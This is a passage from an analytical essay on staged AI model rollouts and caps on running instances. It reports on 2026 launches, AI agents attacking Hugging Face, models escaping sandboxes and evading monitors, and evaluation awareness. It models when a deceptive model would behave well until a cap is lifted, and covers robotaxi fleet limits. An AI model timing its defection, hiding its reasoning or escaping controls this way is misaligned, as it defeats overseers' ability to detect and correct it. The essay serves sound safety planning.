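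Three days later, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from both versions. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that one narrow way of getting around the safeguards should not be cause to recall a model already deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". The order did not affect access to Anthropic's older models.

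The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to reduce the danger, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

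The US government lifted its controls on 30 June, as Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported the next day. Public access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejected harmless programming requests more often. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged them extremely strong.

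This evidence concerned one known way for a user to misuse the model. It had no bearing on whether Fable 5 would make the same mistake in thousands of ordinary sessions. When the model came back, subscribers could at first use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and after 7 July they needed credits. Anthropic applied that limit to each account, so total use still depended on the number of accounts.

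The suspension showed that a developer can withdraw a model from all users on the day it is ordered to. The company did not have to test the model first, because the order left it no choice. A developer that finds a fault itself must first be convinced that the fault is real. OpenAI was convinced of the fault in GPT-4o only after the model had been fully rolled out for two days.

### GPT-6 Astra: from a few customers to subscribers in a day

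OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. OpenAI rolled Astra out to its own staff weeks before the first outside customers got it on 3 September.

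Those first customers were companies in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Paying ChatGPT subscribers who had expected immediate access complained loudly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day, and the company gave paying users a usage-limit reset for each day they waited, according to the Italian report *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

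The wider rollout of GPT-6 Astra had started by 4 September, when Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model was reaching Business customers and Pro subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's most powerful AI model is now available* reported that it began to reach people on the $20 plan within days, a few accounts at a time. Only a small group of testers could use it for the most advanced cybersecurity work, with other Daybreak customers to follow.

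A one-day bake time is long enough to reveal a crash but not a failure with a rare trigger. OpenAI's published safety material for the launch doesn't name any result the company needed from the Daybreak customers before letting in subscribers. Almost all the evidence for the release came from tests before 3 September.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built an imitation of that situation, with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards it has in normal use, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company also ran both models on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its programming agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

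That simulation resembles Google's traffic teeing and uses a large sample. But OpenAI employees use a programming agent mostly for programming, whereas subscribers also ask it for spreadsheets, legal letters and travel bookings.

OpenAI also monitors Astra while customers use it. Classifiers check the reasoning and actions of every session that uses tools, and stop work that looks unauthorised. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may then be able to approve the action, but when software calls the model directly, the task ends. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. The monitors therefore provide weaker evidence about Astra than they did about Sol.

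OpenAI did not release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, even to a first group of customers. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a public release planned for October after the model failed in internal tests to stay reliably within its assigned scope. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September, began with restricted access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

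### Wider access for Anthropic's next models

Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable is open to all users and that organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. This application process replaced April's list of about 50 chosen partners. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) adds that business customers outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans their code for flaws, which gives more people access to the model but limits what they can do with it.

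The public version also became less restricted. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. When the classifiers block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

Anthropic had more direct evidence about the behaviour of Mythos 5.2 than about the models in most of the earlier launches. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release. Anthropic also ran it on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

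That is a large improvement in five months. However, the new models more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Access limits and the number of instances

In all of these launches, the developers limited who could use the model, what it would do for them, or both, but none published a limit on how many instances could run at once. OpenAI gives no maximum in *Path to Astra* or the *Safety overview*, and Anthropic gives none in its posts on Project Glasswing and the return of Fable 5. Either company could have an undisclosed internal limit. The number of processors each company has also limits how many instances it can run, but that limit rises whenever the company buys more or reassigns some from an older model.

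Under a usage allowance, as under a percentage rollout, the number of instances can grow with the number of subscribers without anyone at the company having to decide that this is safe. An allowance resembles a ceiling on instances more than the other methods do, because it is a number and applies to everyone on a plan, but it limits each subscriber's use rather than the total.

A short list of customers limits numbers even less reliably now that one customer can run a whole crowd of agents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model as able to coordinate "hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents", which are further agents that it directs. In one demonstration, reported in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, more than 1,000 agents worked over eight days on a prototype operating system. If 1,000 of them ran the whole time and a shared fault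 did the earlier $40 of damage an hour in each, the loss would be

1,000 × 192 hours × $40 = $7.7 million,

all from one customer. If each of the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing did the same with a model of this kind, 200,000 instances would be running at once. From the outside, a programme with 200 members would still look like a cautious early stage.

OpenAI came closest to limiting how many instances ran at once when it restricted its internal training. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some training of its most advanced models, including Astra, for two weeks, then continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. These runs usually have many copies of a model attempt tasks at the same time, so holding them back probably reduced the number of instances working at once.

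OpenAI didn't publish the size of any run. It restarted the large run on 28 August because new safety and security requirements were in place, but it didn't describe raising the number of copies in steps as each smaller run went well. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model respects its instructions and restrictions, before its own staff can use it. OpenAI doesn't say that it limits how many instances run after the model passes.

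The companies had good reason to restrict access, because their main worry in 2026 was that a malicious customer would use a model to attack others. One such customer can do great harm with a few instances, so a ceiling of 5,000 instances would be almost useless if attackers were among the permitted users. Vetting customers, and blocking dangerous requests from those who have not been vetted, addresses the problem more directly.

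OpenAI also prepared for the possibility that Astra itself would act without authorisation. It relies on training, pre-release tests and monitors that stop individual sessions. If the monitors detect the behaviour, they can stop it in every session, which a ceiling on the number of instances could not do. But every session has the same monitors, so behaviour that gets past them in one session can get past them in all. A ceiling would then limit the damage even if nobody had detected the behaviour.

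## Whether a model could behave well until the cap is lifted

A canary is useful because a new version usually behaves the same way at small scale as at large scale. A model inclined to defect may be an exception, since it stands to gain more by defecting after the developer lifts the cap. It could behave well until then, and engineers who monitored every session of the small stage might find nothing wrong.

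Lenders who start strangers on small loans face the same problem, because a dishonest borrower can repay a small one to get a larger loan. Economists have worked out when this happens, and much of what they found applies to a rollout.

### Starting small with a stranger

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The other person is either a friend, who wants the same things, or an enemy, who wants the opposite, and can show reliability only through actions because words prove nothing. An enemy gives good advice while little is at stake to earn trust, then gives bad advice on a matter important enough to be worth losing that trust. The theory explains why long relationships can work without contracts, and when someone gains by betraying the trust they have earned. It assumes that a friend is always reliable, since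 otherwise good advice would not be evidence of friendship, and that an enemy cares about later rounds.

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who doubt each other. They set the stakes together, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. Watson studies an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither partner would gain by abandoning alone, in which the stakes start low and rise. He shows that it is the only equilibrium that passes a strong test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate later. When both partners have doubts, the stakes rise faster and untrustworthy partners reveal themselves sooner than when only one does. A rollout is closer to the slower, one-sided case, because the developer is unsure of the model but the model has little need to test the developer.

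A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999; journal version 2002), studies the most efficient equilibria in a similar partnership. Again the partners generally start small. Untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly, and two good partners can reach cooperation however pessimistic they were at the start. This result depends on the partners being free to choose the stakes, so that they can start low enough to survive a betrayal.

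Rising stakes make the future count for more relative to the present, which gives an honest partner more reason to stay but a dishonest one more reason to wait. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* examines this trade-off over three periods, with an agent who is either good or bad. If the first period's stakes are high enough, the bad agent has no reason to protect his reputation and takes what he can immediately. The employer would then learn at once which type he is, but an employer who doubts the agent would not hire him on those terms. She does best to start small and raise the stakes gradually.

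### People playing for rising stakes

*Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) tested these ideas on 684 students. In each round, a sender chose how much trust to place in a receiver (none, low, medium or high), and the receiver either returned it or defaulted. At high trust, if the receiver returned it, the receiver earned 42 points and the sender 56. If the receiver defaulted, the receiver earned 80 and the sender nothing. After every round there was a 75% chance of another, so nobody knew which would be the last. One receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust.

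In theory, a receiver who cares only about money will sometimes return low trust to pass for the computer, and will default as soon as the sender moves up to medium trust. Many students behaved roughly this way. In the first round of the basic game, human receivers returned low trust 59% of the time, medium trust 29% and high trust 24%. In a questionnaire afterwards, many said they had imitated the computer in the hope that the sender would trust them with more.

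Senders therefore learned little from good behaviour at low stakes. Before the first round, a sender had a 12.5% chance of facing the computer. Given those return rates, the chance rose to only about 19% after a receiver returned low trust, but to about 38% after a receiver returned high trust.

Senders who raised the stakes gradually and stopped at the first default earned the most. Kartal and colleagues also ran versions in which a sender could choose only high trust or none. In the basic game, steps lowered pairs' joint earnings from 0.46 to 0.33, on a scale where 0 is no trust and 1 is full cooperation. Steps raised joint earnings, from 0.01 to 0.13, only in the game where trust paid senders less and three receivers in eight were computers that always defaulted.

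In the basic all-or-nothing game, trusting is worthwhile if at least 16% of receivers are trustworthy, because the sender loses 24 points once if a receiver defaults but gains 32 extra points every round with a good partner. If the sender lost 1,000 points from a default, about 89% of receivers would need to be trustworthy. A developer who thinks its model is very probably trustworthy may therefore still want to start small if the worst loss is far larger than the benefit of a quick release.

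*Building rational cooperation on their own*, by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, reports an experiment in which pairs of strangers played a two-round game for money. In each round, a player could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. The total at stake was fixed, but the share left for the second round varied. Joint earnings were highest when about two-thirds of the stakes were in the second round, whether a computer or the players chose the split.

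Andreoni and colleagues explain that leaving even more for the second round does not help, because people then give up less by cooperating in the first. More of those who intend to cheat later therefore cooperate at first, and first-round cooperation predicts less about what people will do next. Leaving two-thirds for the second round makes it twice the size of the first, whereas a tenfold step in a rollout is like leaving 91%. The researchers assume that many players prefer to cooperate if they expect their partner to do the same. This is reasonable for students, but whether it holds for language models is an open question.

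*Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban, Rigdon and colleagues, 2008) found mixed support for small steps when it compared growing investments with a single investment, shrinking investments and a free choice.

### How fast a rollout can grow

None of these models describes a software rollout, so the following condition is a simplified one for that case. Suppose that each instance would gain g by defecting, that all instances would defect in the same stage, and that the developer would then withdraw the AI model. N(t) is the number of instances in stage t. The AI model behaves as if a gain one stage later is worth δ (delta) times the same gain now, and s is the probability that the version will still be in use one stage later.

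Defecting now brings a total gain of g·N(t). Waiting one stage brings δ·s·g·N(t + 1) on average. The g cancels, so defecting now is at least as good as waiting one stage when

N(t) ≥ δ·s·N(t + 1).

In other words, the number of instances must grow by a factor of no more than 1/(δ·s) per stage.

Early defection is better for the developer than late defection. In the earlier example, 100,000 purchasing agents could each divert $200. If they defect when the rollout is at 1%, they take $200,000 and reveal that the model is untrustworthy, whereas they take $20 million if they wait for full release.

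With δ·s = 0.8, early defection requires the cap to grow by a factor of no more than 1.25 per stage, so getting from 1% to 100% takes at least 21 steps. A rollout that goes from 1% to 10% to 100% rewards waiting unless δ·s is below 0.1. That would mean that the version had less than a one in ten chance of surviving to the next stage, or that the model's behaviour gave almost no weight to the future.

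| δ·s | Largest growth per stage that still favours early defection | Steps from 1% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 times | 90 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 times | 44 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 times | 21 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 2 |

The limit has to hold at every step, because one large step can make it worth waiting through several small ones. Suppose a developer goes from 1,000 instances to 1,200 and then to 12,000, with δ·s still at 0.8. Waiting one stage is worth the gains of 0.8 × 1,200 = 960 instances, less than the 1,000 available now, but waiting two stages is worth 0.64 × 12,000 = 7,680.

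The condition also fits the students' game. A receiver earned 15 points in a round without trust. Defaulting earned him 27 more than that at low trust, 57 more at medium and 65 more at high. The rules made a point in the next round worth half a point now, so the limit on growth was 1/0.5 = 2. From low to medium, the gain from defaulting grew 2.1 times, so waiting was better for him. From medium to high it grew only 1.14 times, so defaulting at medium was better. Both results hold when we also count what the receiver earned by returning.

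Splitting the same rollout into more steps doesn't help, because δ and s depend mainly on how much time passes. If δ·s is 0.8 over a month, it is about 0.95 over a week, so the number of instances can grow by a factor of at most about 1.06 each week, which compounds to the same 1.25 over a month. The result depends on how fast the number of instances grows relative to how soon the version is likely to go out of use.

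This makes the limit hard to meet in practice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and its second successor, Fable 5.2, in November, so each version was the newest for about 11 weeks. If a version has a 1 in 11 chance of going out of use each week and the model cares as much about next month as about today (δ = 1), the number of instances could grow by at most 10% a week. The rollout from 1% to 100% would then take about 48 weeks, more than four times the version's expected life. Older versions often stay in service after a successor arrives, which raises s and slows the permitted growth further.

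Few developers would accept a rollout that lasted longer than the product. In a faster rollout, a clean early stage gives no evidence against a model that would wait until the cap is lifted to misbehave. A developer that saw a 1% chance of having such a model before the rollout should still see a 1% chance after the early stage, whether that stage handled 30,000 sessions or 30 million. Those sessions are still good evidence about ordinary faults.

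### After the last increase

Small steps also stop helping at the last stage. The model has no larger cap to wait for, so if it has held back until then, it gains most by defecting immediately. Only the final cap limits its total gain, which is at most C·g for a cap of C instances. The deposit discussed earlier must be at least this large.

The gradual rollout may even have made matters worse, since by the time the cap is lifted the model has a long record of good behaviour and the developer may have relaxed its checks, as Rogers did. A developer should instead watch the model most closely just after each increase in the cap, especially the last. Closer monitoring can shorten a defection at full scale, though it will not prevent one.

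It may be unclear which increase is the last, because the number of instances continues to grow with demand after a percentage rollout reaches 100%. If that number doubles at every stage and δ·s is 0.8, a model has a reason to keep waiting, and a reason to defect when growth slows. A fixed ceiling stops growth at a number the developer chose. The developer should therefore base the ceiling on the loss it could withstand if every instance defected on the day the ceiling was reached, not on how well the earlier stages went.

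The date a version goes out of service also matters, because it is the last chance to defect. Most economic models that favour starting small avoid this problem by having no fixed end. Kartal and colleagues explain that players generally can't build trust gradually in a game with a known number of rounds, because each new round leaves less future to protect. In an earlier experiment with a known number of rounds, by Brown and colleagues, the employers and workers who cooperated successfully did so with high wages and high effort from the beginning.

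### Reasons a model might not wait

A model that can't tell which stage it is in can't choose to defect only in a late one. If a rollout has three stages of equal length, with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 instances, about 90% of all instances run in the last stage, so an instance with no other information should guess that it is in full release. If instances defect on that guess, those in the first stage will defect too, while the damage is still small. But if the first stage is unusual, with special instructions or different customers, the model could recognize it and avoid defecting there.

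But an instance may have other information, such as the developer's launch announcement if it can search the web. Keeping future increases secret is not enough either. If there is a 10% chance that the next stage will be ten times as large and a 90% chance that it will be the same size, it will be 1.9 times as large on average. With δ·s = 0.8, waiting is worth 1.52 times as much as defecting now.

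Waiting for the cap to be lifted also requires an instance to act for the benefit of later copies. An instance that pursues only what it can gain in its own session has no reason to wait, so it will defect at the first opportunity, in a canary or anywhere else. The size of the next stage matters only if the instance acts for the total gain of all copies. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated by exchanging messages while they were running. Holding back for months on behalf of instances that don't exist yet is different and probably harder.

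A model might also get something from staying in use. Let v be what each instance gains per stage by behaving well, and suppose that defection ends this. If the number of instances stays the same and the version has no fixed end date, behaving well for as long as the version lasts is worth v/(1 − δ·s) per instance. That is at least g if

v ≥ (1 − δ·s)·g.

With g = $200 and δ·s = 0.8, the model would never gain by defecting if continued use were worth the equivalent of at least $40 per stage to it. A smaller value v still makes the canary less informative, because the model earns something while it waits. The limit on growth per stage becomes (1 − v/g)/(δ·s), so v = $20 lowers it from 1.25 times to 1.125 times, and the rollout would need 40 steps instead of 21. If the version has a known last stage, a model with v = $100 would behave well until that stage and then defect, since $200 is more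 than $100 and there is no future use to lose.

*Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes* (Gryglewicz and Kolb, 2022) analyses an agent, either strong or weak, who in each period continues or quits for good. She earns more from continuing when her reputation is better and when the stakes, which vary at random, are higher. A strong agent always continues. A weak one continues when the stakes are high but is tempted to quit when they are low. Each time she continues when the stakes reach a new low, her reputation rises, and she will not quit later unless they fall lower still.

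If AI models were like this, a small first stage would be an excellent test, and a model that passed it would be even more reliable at scale. But the result depends on quitting being worth the same whatever the stakes (the formal model sets it to zero). A purchasing agent can steal more when more copies are running, so the example of the stranger repaying a small loan fits it better. Which case fits a given AI model depends on whether running more copies adds more to what it gains from staying in use or to what it could take by defecting.

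Finally, a model that waits gives the developer more time to discover its intentions. If the developer's research has a 10% chance per stage of exposing them before the model acts, δ·s falls from 0.8 to 0.72, and the permitted growth rises from 1.25 to 1.39 times per stage. Better monitoring also helps by lowering the chance that a later defection succeeds. If that chance halves from one stage to the next, the permitted growth doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 times. A tenfold step would favour early defection only if the chance of success fell to an eighth of its previous value. That might happen once, after a developer installs a much better monitor, but it seems unlikely at every stage.

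### What tests have found

Nobody has reported a commercial model that behaved well in a small release and defected in a large one. There is evidence on the related question of whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes that evaluators keep assessing models during training and deployment, cites Schoen and Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. While OpenAI was training o3 to become more capable, the rate at which the model stated that it was being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. Those statements are visible only because o3 wrote out its reasoning. The paper warns that signs of a hidden aim can grow during training and then vanish if the model stops writing out such reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. An evaluator who sees only the finished model would miss them.

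*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to six models to separate test prompts from prompts like those in ordinary use. At each model's best layer, the probe scored above 0.7, which means that, given one prompt of each kind, it would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time. All six models therefore carry some information about whether they are in a test, but this does not show that they act on it. The paper also reports that awareness of tests seems to increase with model size.

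The most direct evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested comes from 2025 work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, described in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026). The models often mentioned the test in their written reasoning, and misbehaviour reliably increased when researchers intervened to remove that awareness. Some of the good behaviour was therefore a response to being tested. The 2026 paper's thesis, as its title indicates, is that models also act out misbehaviour to please researchers, so a test may make a model look better or worse than it is.

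A canary has an advantage over such tests because its requests come from real customers. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test should misbehave in a canary, unless it mistakes the canary for a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* also describes models that are harmless in evaluations but turn harmful when they meet data from after their training ended. Live requests contain such data from the first day, so a canary could expose this trigger. By contrast, the Google policy that triggered dormant code in 2025 arrived only after the rollout.

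These experiments compared tests with ordinary use, not small releases with large ones. To get past a canary, a model would have to recognise that a release was still small and then pass up real opportunities to misbehave for weeks or months. That is much harder than spotting an artificial prompt, and there is little evidence that models can do it. It would also be very hard to detect in advance, because a model doing this would look the same as a trustworthy one until many instances were running.

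## Counting instances and enforcing a ceiling

To enforce a ceiling of 5,000 instances, a developer has to track how many are running and refuse to start another once 5,000 are running. This is mostly bookkeeping when the model runs on the developer's own machines, but the result depends heavily on what the developer counts as an instance.

### Five ways to count one job

Suppose a law firm asks an agent to check 400 contracts, and the agent starts 40 sub-agents to read ten contracts each. The firm has given out one task, but 41 instances are running. An agent needs no computation while it waits for a file to open, so perhaps only ten of the 41 are producing text on the developer's servers at any moment. If each of those ten writes 50 tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per second, the job uses 500 tokens per second, which might occupy a twentieth of one machine.

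| Unit | The law firm's job | What the unit misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 | Sub-agents |
| Sessions | 41 | How fast each agent works |
| Requests in progress | about 10 | Agents that are waiting |
| Tokens per second | about 500 | How many agents share the work |
| Machines | about 1/20 | How many sessions fit on each machine |

A ceiling on tasks would do very little to limit the number of instances. Anthropic's demonstration of more than 1,000 agents building an operating system would count as one task, so 5,000 tasks of that size would mean over five million instances.

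The session is the best unit for limiting a shared failure, if the developer counts every sub-agent and every waiting agent. An agent waiting for a supplier's reply uses no processor time, but it may still hold a bank password, and the reply could trigger the failure.

A session count doesn't measure how fast each instance works. If faster processors let each instance write 500 tokens per second instead of 50, a ceiling of 5,000 instances allows ten times as much work per hour, and a faulty agent can do more damage before anyone stops it. A developer can guard against this by also limiting total tokens per second.

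Machines are the easiest unit for an outside inspector to check, since they are physical objects that the developer has to buy or rent. But one machine might hold hundreds of short chats or only a few sessions that each contain a long book, and engineers keep fitting more sessions on the same equipment. A limit of 1,000 machines could allow twice as many instances next year without anyone raising it.

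Counting sub-agents toward the ceiling can cause a deadlock. If 5,000 agents fill every slot and each needs a sub-agent to continue, they all wait for a slot that none of them will release, and the service stops. The developer can prevent this by requiring each task to reserve all the slots it might need before it starts, though this leaves some slots idle.

### Slots and daily totals

A ceiling of 1,000 slots allows 144,000 ten-minute sessions a day, because each slot can serve 144. It allows 1.44 million one-minute sessions a day, but only 3,000 eight-hour sessions. Under Little's law, the average number of sessions running equals the number started per minute times their average length in minutes. A new version that finishes the same jobs in half the time therefore doubles the number of sessions a ceiling allows.

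A developer with short sessions therefore needs a daily limit too, for the reason given in the earlier loss arithmetic. It could enforce a limit of 20,000 sessions a day by allowing about 830 an hour, which would spread them over 24 hours and keep only about 140 slots busy. With only a daily cutoff, 1,000 busy slots would reach the limit in 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the engineers would see no sessions from the rest of the day.

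### Control points for a hosted model

Every request to a hosted model passes through servers that can refuse it. Developers already enforce several limits there, but they introduced them mostly for reasons other than preventing shared failure.

The most common limit is the account rate limit, which restricts the requests or tokens that one customer can use per minute. AI companies typically raise it as the customer spends more. It shares scarce processors among customers and limits the bill if a thief steals a customer's password or a program runs out of control. Like the usage allowance on Fable 5, it does not limit the total number of instances running at once, and the limits of all the accounts can add up to far more than the developer could serve. If 20,000 customers may each run 50 sessions, the total is a million. Most customers use a small part of their allowance on an ordinary day,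 but a market crash might make all their agents busy at once.

A concurrency limit caps how many requests are in progress at once, not how many agents are running. An agent makes many requests in a session and has none in progress while it waits for tools. If agents spend three quarters of their time waiting, a limit of 1,000 requests allows about 4,000 agents.

A customer who buys reserved capacity pays for a guaranteed amount of computation, and the developer sets machines aside to provide it. This works against a ceiling, because the developer may break the contract if it lowers the ceiling quickly. The contract for a new model should say that the developer can lower the ceiling quickly.

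To enforce a ceiling, a developer could require every session, including each sub-agent's, to get a permit from a central counter and renew it every minute. If a session crashed, its permit would expire and free the slot. Customers who run the agent's software on their own computers could still pass ten jobs through one permit. The developer could try to detect this by looking for sessions that jump between unrelated jobs, or avoid it by running the agents' software on its own computers.

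A large service also runs in several data centres. If each one receives the others' counts five seconds late, and customers start 200 sessions a second, the total can exceed the ceiling by about 1,000. Giving each of ten data centres a fixed share of 500 slots prevents this, but quiet data centres will then have empty slots while busy ones turn customers away. If the counter breaks, the servers should send new sessions to the old model, because otherwise the ceiling would disappear too, possibly when it is needed.

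### What a developer's counter does not see

Amazon and Google sell access to Claude on their own platforms, and a counter on Anthropic's servers would miss those sessions unless the two companies shared their counts. The simplest solution is to divide the ceiling, for example into 3,000 instances for Anthropic and 1,000 for each cloud company, and write the shares into the contracts.

Customers can also get around account limits by opening several accounts, or by buying from a reseller that pools many customers' use. A ceiling on the whole version still holds, because every session takes a slot. But multiple accounts can distort the evidence from an early stage, because one customer with 40 accounts could fill most of the slots while appearing to be 40 customers.

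A count of running instances does not include the notes and programs that sessions leave behind. Many agents keep notes for the next session, so a mistaken instruction can outlast the session that wrote it. It can also survive a rollback if the old model reads the new model's notes. An agent may also write an ordinary program that runs every night. Under a ceiling of 5,000 instances, agents could in time leave 100,000 such programs running, and withdrawing the model would stop none of them. The developer can reduce the problem by labelling notes and programs with the model version that created them, so engineers can find them later.

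A developer cannot enforce a ceiling once it publishes a model's weights. Anyone can download them and run as many instances as their hardware allows, and the developer can neither count the copies nor withdraw them. The same is true if somebody steals the weights. A developer can host the model under a cap before publishing it, but publication then raises the limit from a few thousand instances to an unlimited number in one step that cannot be reversed. The hosted trial also provides little evidence about versions that other people train further, including to remove the safeguards.

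### The US limit of 2,500 vehicles

Governments have limited the number of driverless cars, which are much easier to count than sessions because each car runs one copy of its operator's driving software and carries a number plate.

With an exemption, a manufacturer may sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year in the United States that do not fully meet federal safety standards, according to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. The manufacturer must show that the vehicles are as safe as ones that meet the standards, and that the exemption is in the public interest. The standards assume a human driver, so a car without a steering wheel or brake pedals needs an exemption.

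The limit therefore depends on how the car is built. Claims Journal's *US Agency Streamlining Self-Driving Car Exemption Reviews* (2025) explains that a fully self-driving car with the required human controls needs no approval from NHTSA. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses Jaguar cars built for human drivers, and its fleet has grown to more than 4,000 vehicles. The 2,500 limit is also annual, so a manufacturer could put 5,000 exempt cars on the road over two years.

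General Motors asked NHTSA in 2018 to let it deploy up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels or brake pedals, and withdrew the request in 2020. It applied again in 2022 and withdrew again. No robotaxi received a commercial exemption until 30 July 2026, when the agency allowed Amazon's subsidiary Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, as announced in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. One condition resembles a gate, because the agency can issue "Operational Authorizations" and expand them as Zoox's technology matures, according to the law firm Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

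The cap was therefore still 2,500 in the summer of 2026, though the government wanted to remove it. On 22 July Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, asked Congress to "lift restrictive deployment caps", according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). In February, a bill before the House of Representatives included "significant reforms" to the exemption process, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). The May version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), lists no section on them. In June the committee still had no consensus on its main driverless-car bill, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026).

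NHTSA is also rewriting its standards for controls, mirrors and lights, and says individual exemptions may then become unnecessary. If so, the limit would stop applying to robotaxis without Congress having raised it.

Washington, DC, has considered something closer to a deployment ceiling. A bill before its council in November 2026 would allow 800 driverless cars across all operators, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026), and 200 per operator, according to Rogers's *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (2026). The limit per operator matters more for shared faults, because one operator's cars run the same software and a fault in it could stop at most a quarter of the 800. Charles Allen, the councilmember behind the bill, mainly cited pedestrian safety and congestion.

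### California and Cruise

In August 2023, California limited how many driverless cars Cruise could run at once. A Cruise robotaxi had entered a San Francisco intersection on a green light and collided with a fire engine answering a call, injuring the robotaxi's passenger. Within two days, Cruise could run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, about half its previous fleet.

Hull (2023) reported that officials had ordered the cut to Cruise's fleet. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said in a statement, quoted in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*, that it had "requested" the cut, and Cruise agreed. The distinction probably mattered little to Cruise, which needed the DMV's permit to operate.

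The daytime number was presumably lower because the streets were busier. An AI developer could vary a ceiling in the same way, for example by allowing fewer trading agents while the stock market is open.

The limit was to last until the DMV had finished its investigation and Cruise had taken "appropriate corrective actions". The statement did not specify a distance or accident rate that would be enough to lift the limit, and no evidence ever led the DMV to raise it. About six weeks after the limit began, a Cruise robotaxi seriously injured a pedestrian. Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* that California suspended the company's permit that month and Cruise took its entire driverless fleet off the road. The ceiling reduced the number of cars that could fail at once, but a single car caused the injury.

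### Robotaxis that stopped together

On 20 December 2025 a power failure knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, but so many asked for confirmation at once that replies were slow, and the waiting cars blocked traffic.

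The Ukrainian site GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* summarises an investigation of city records by the magazine Fast Company. On the day of a power failure, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another delayed firefighters on their way to the burning substation that had caused the failure.

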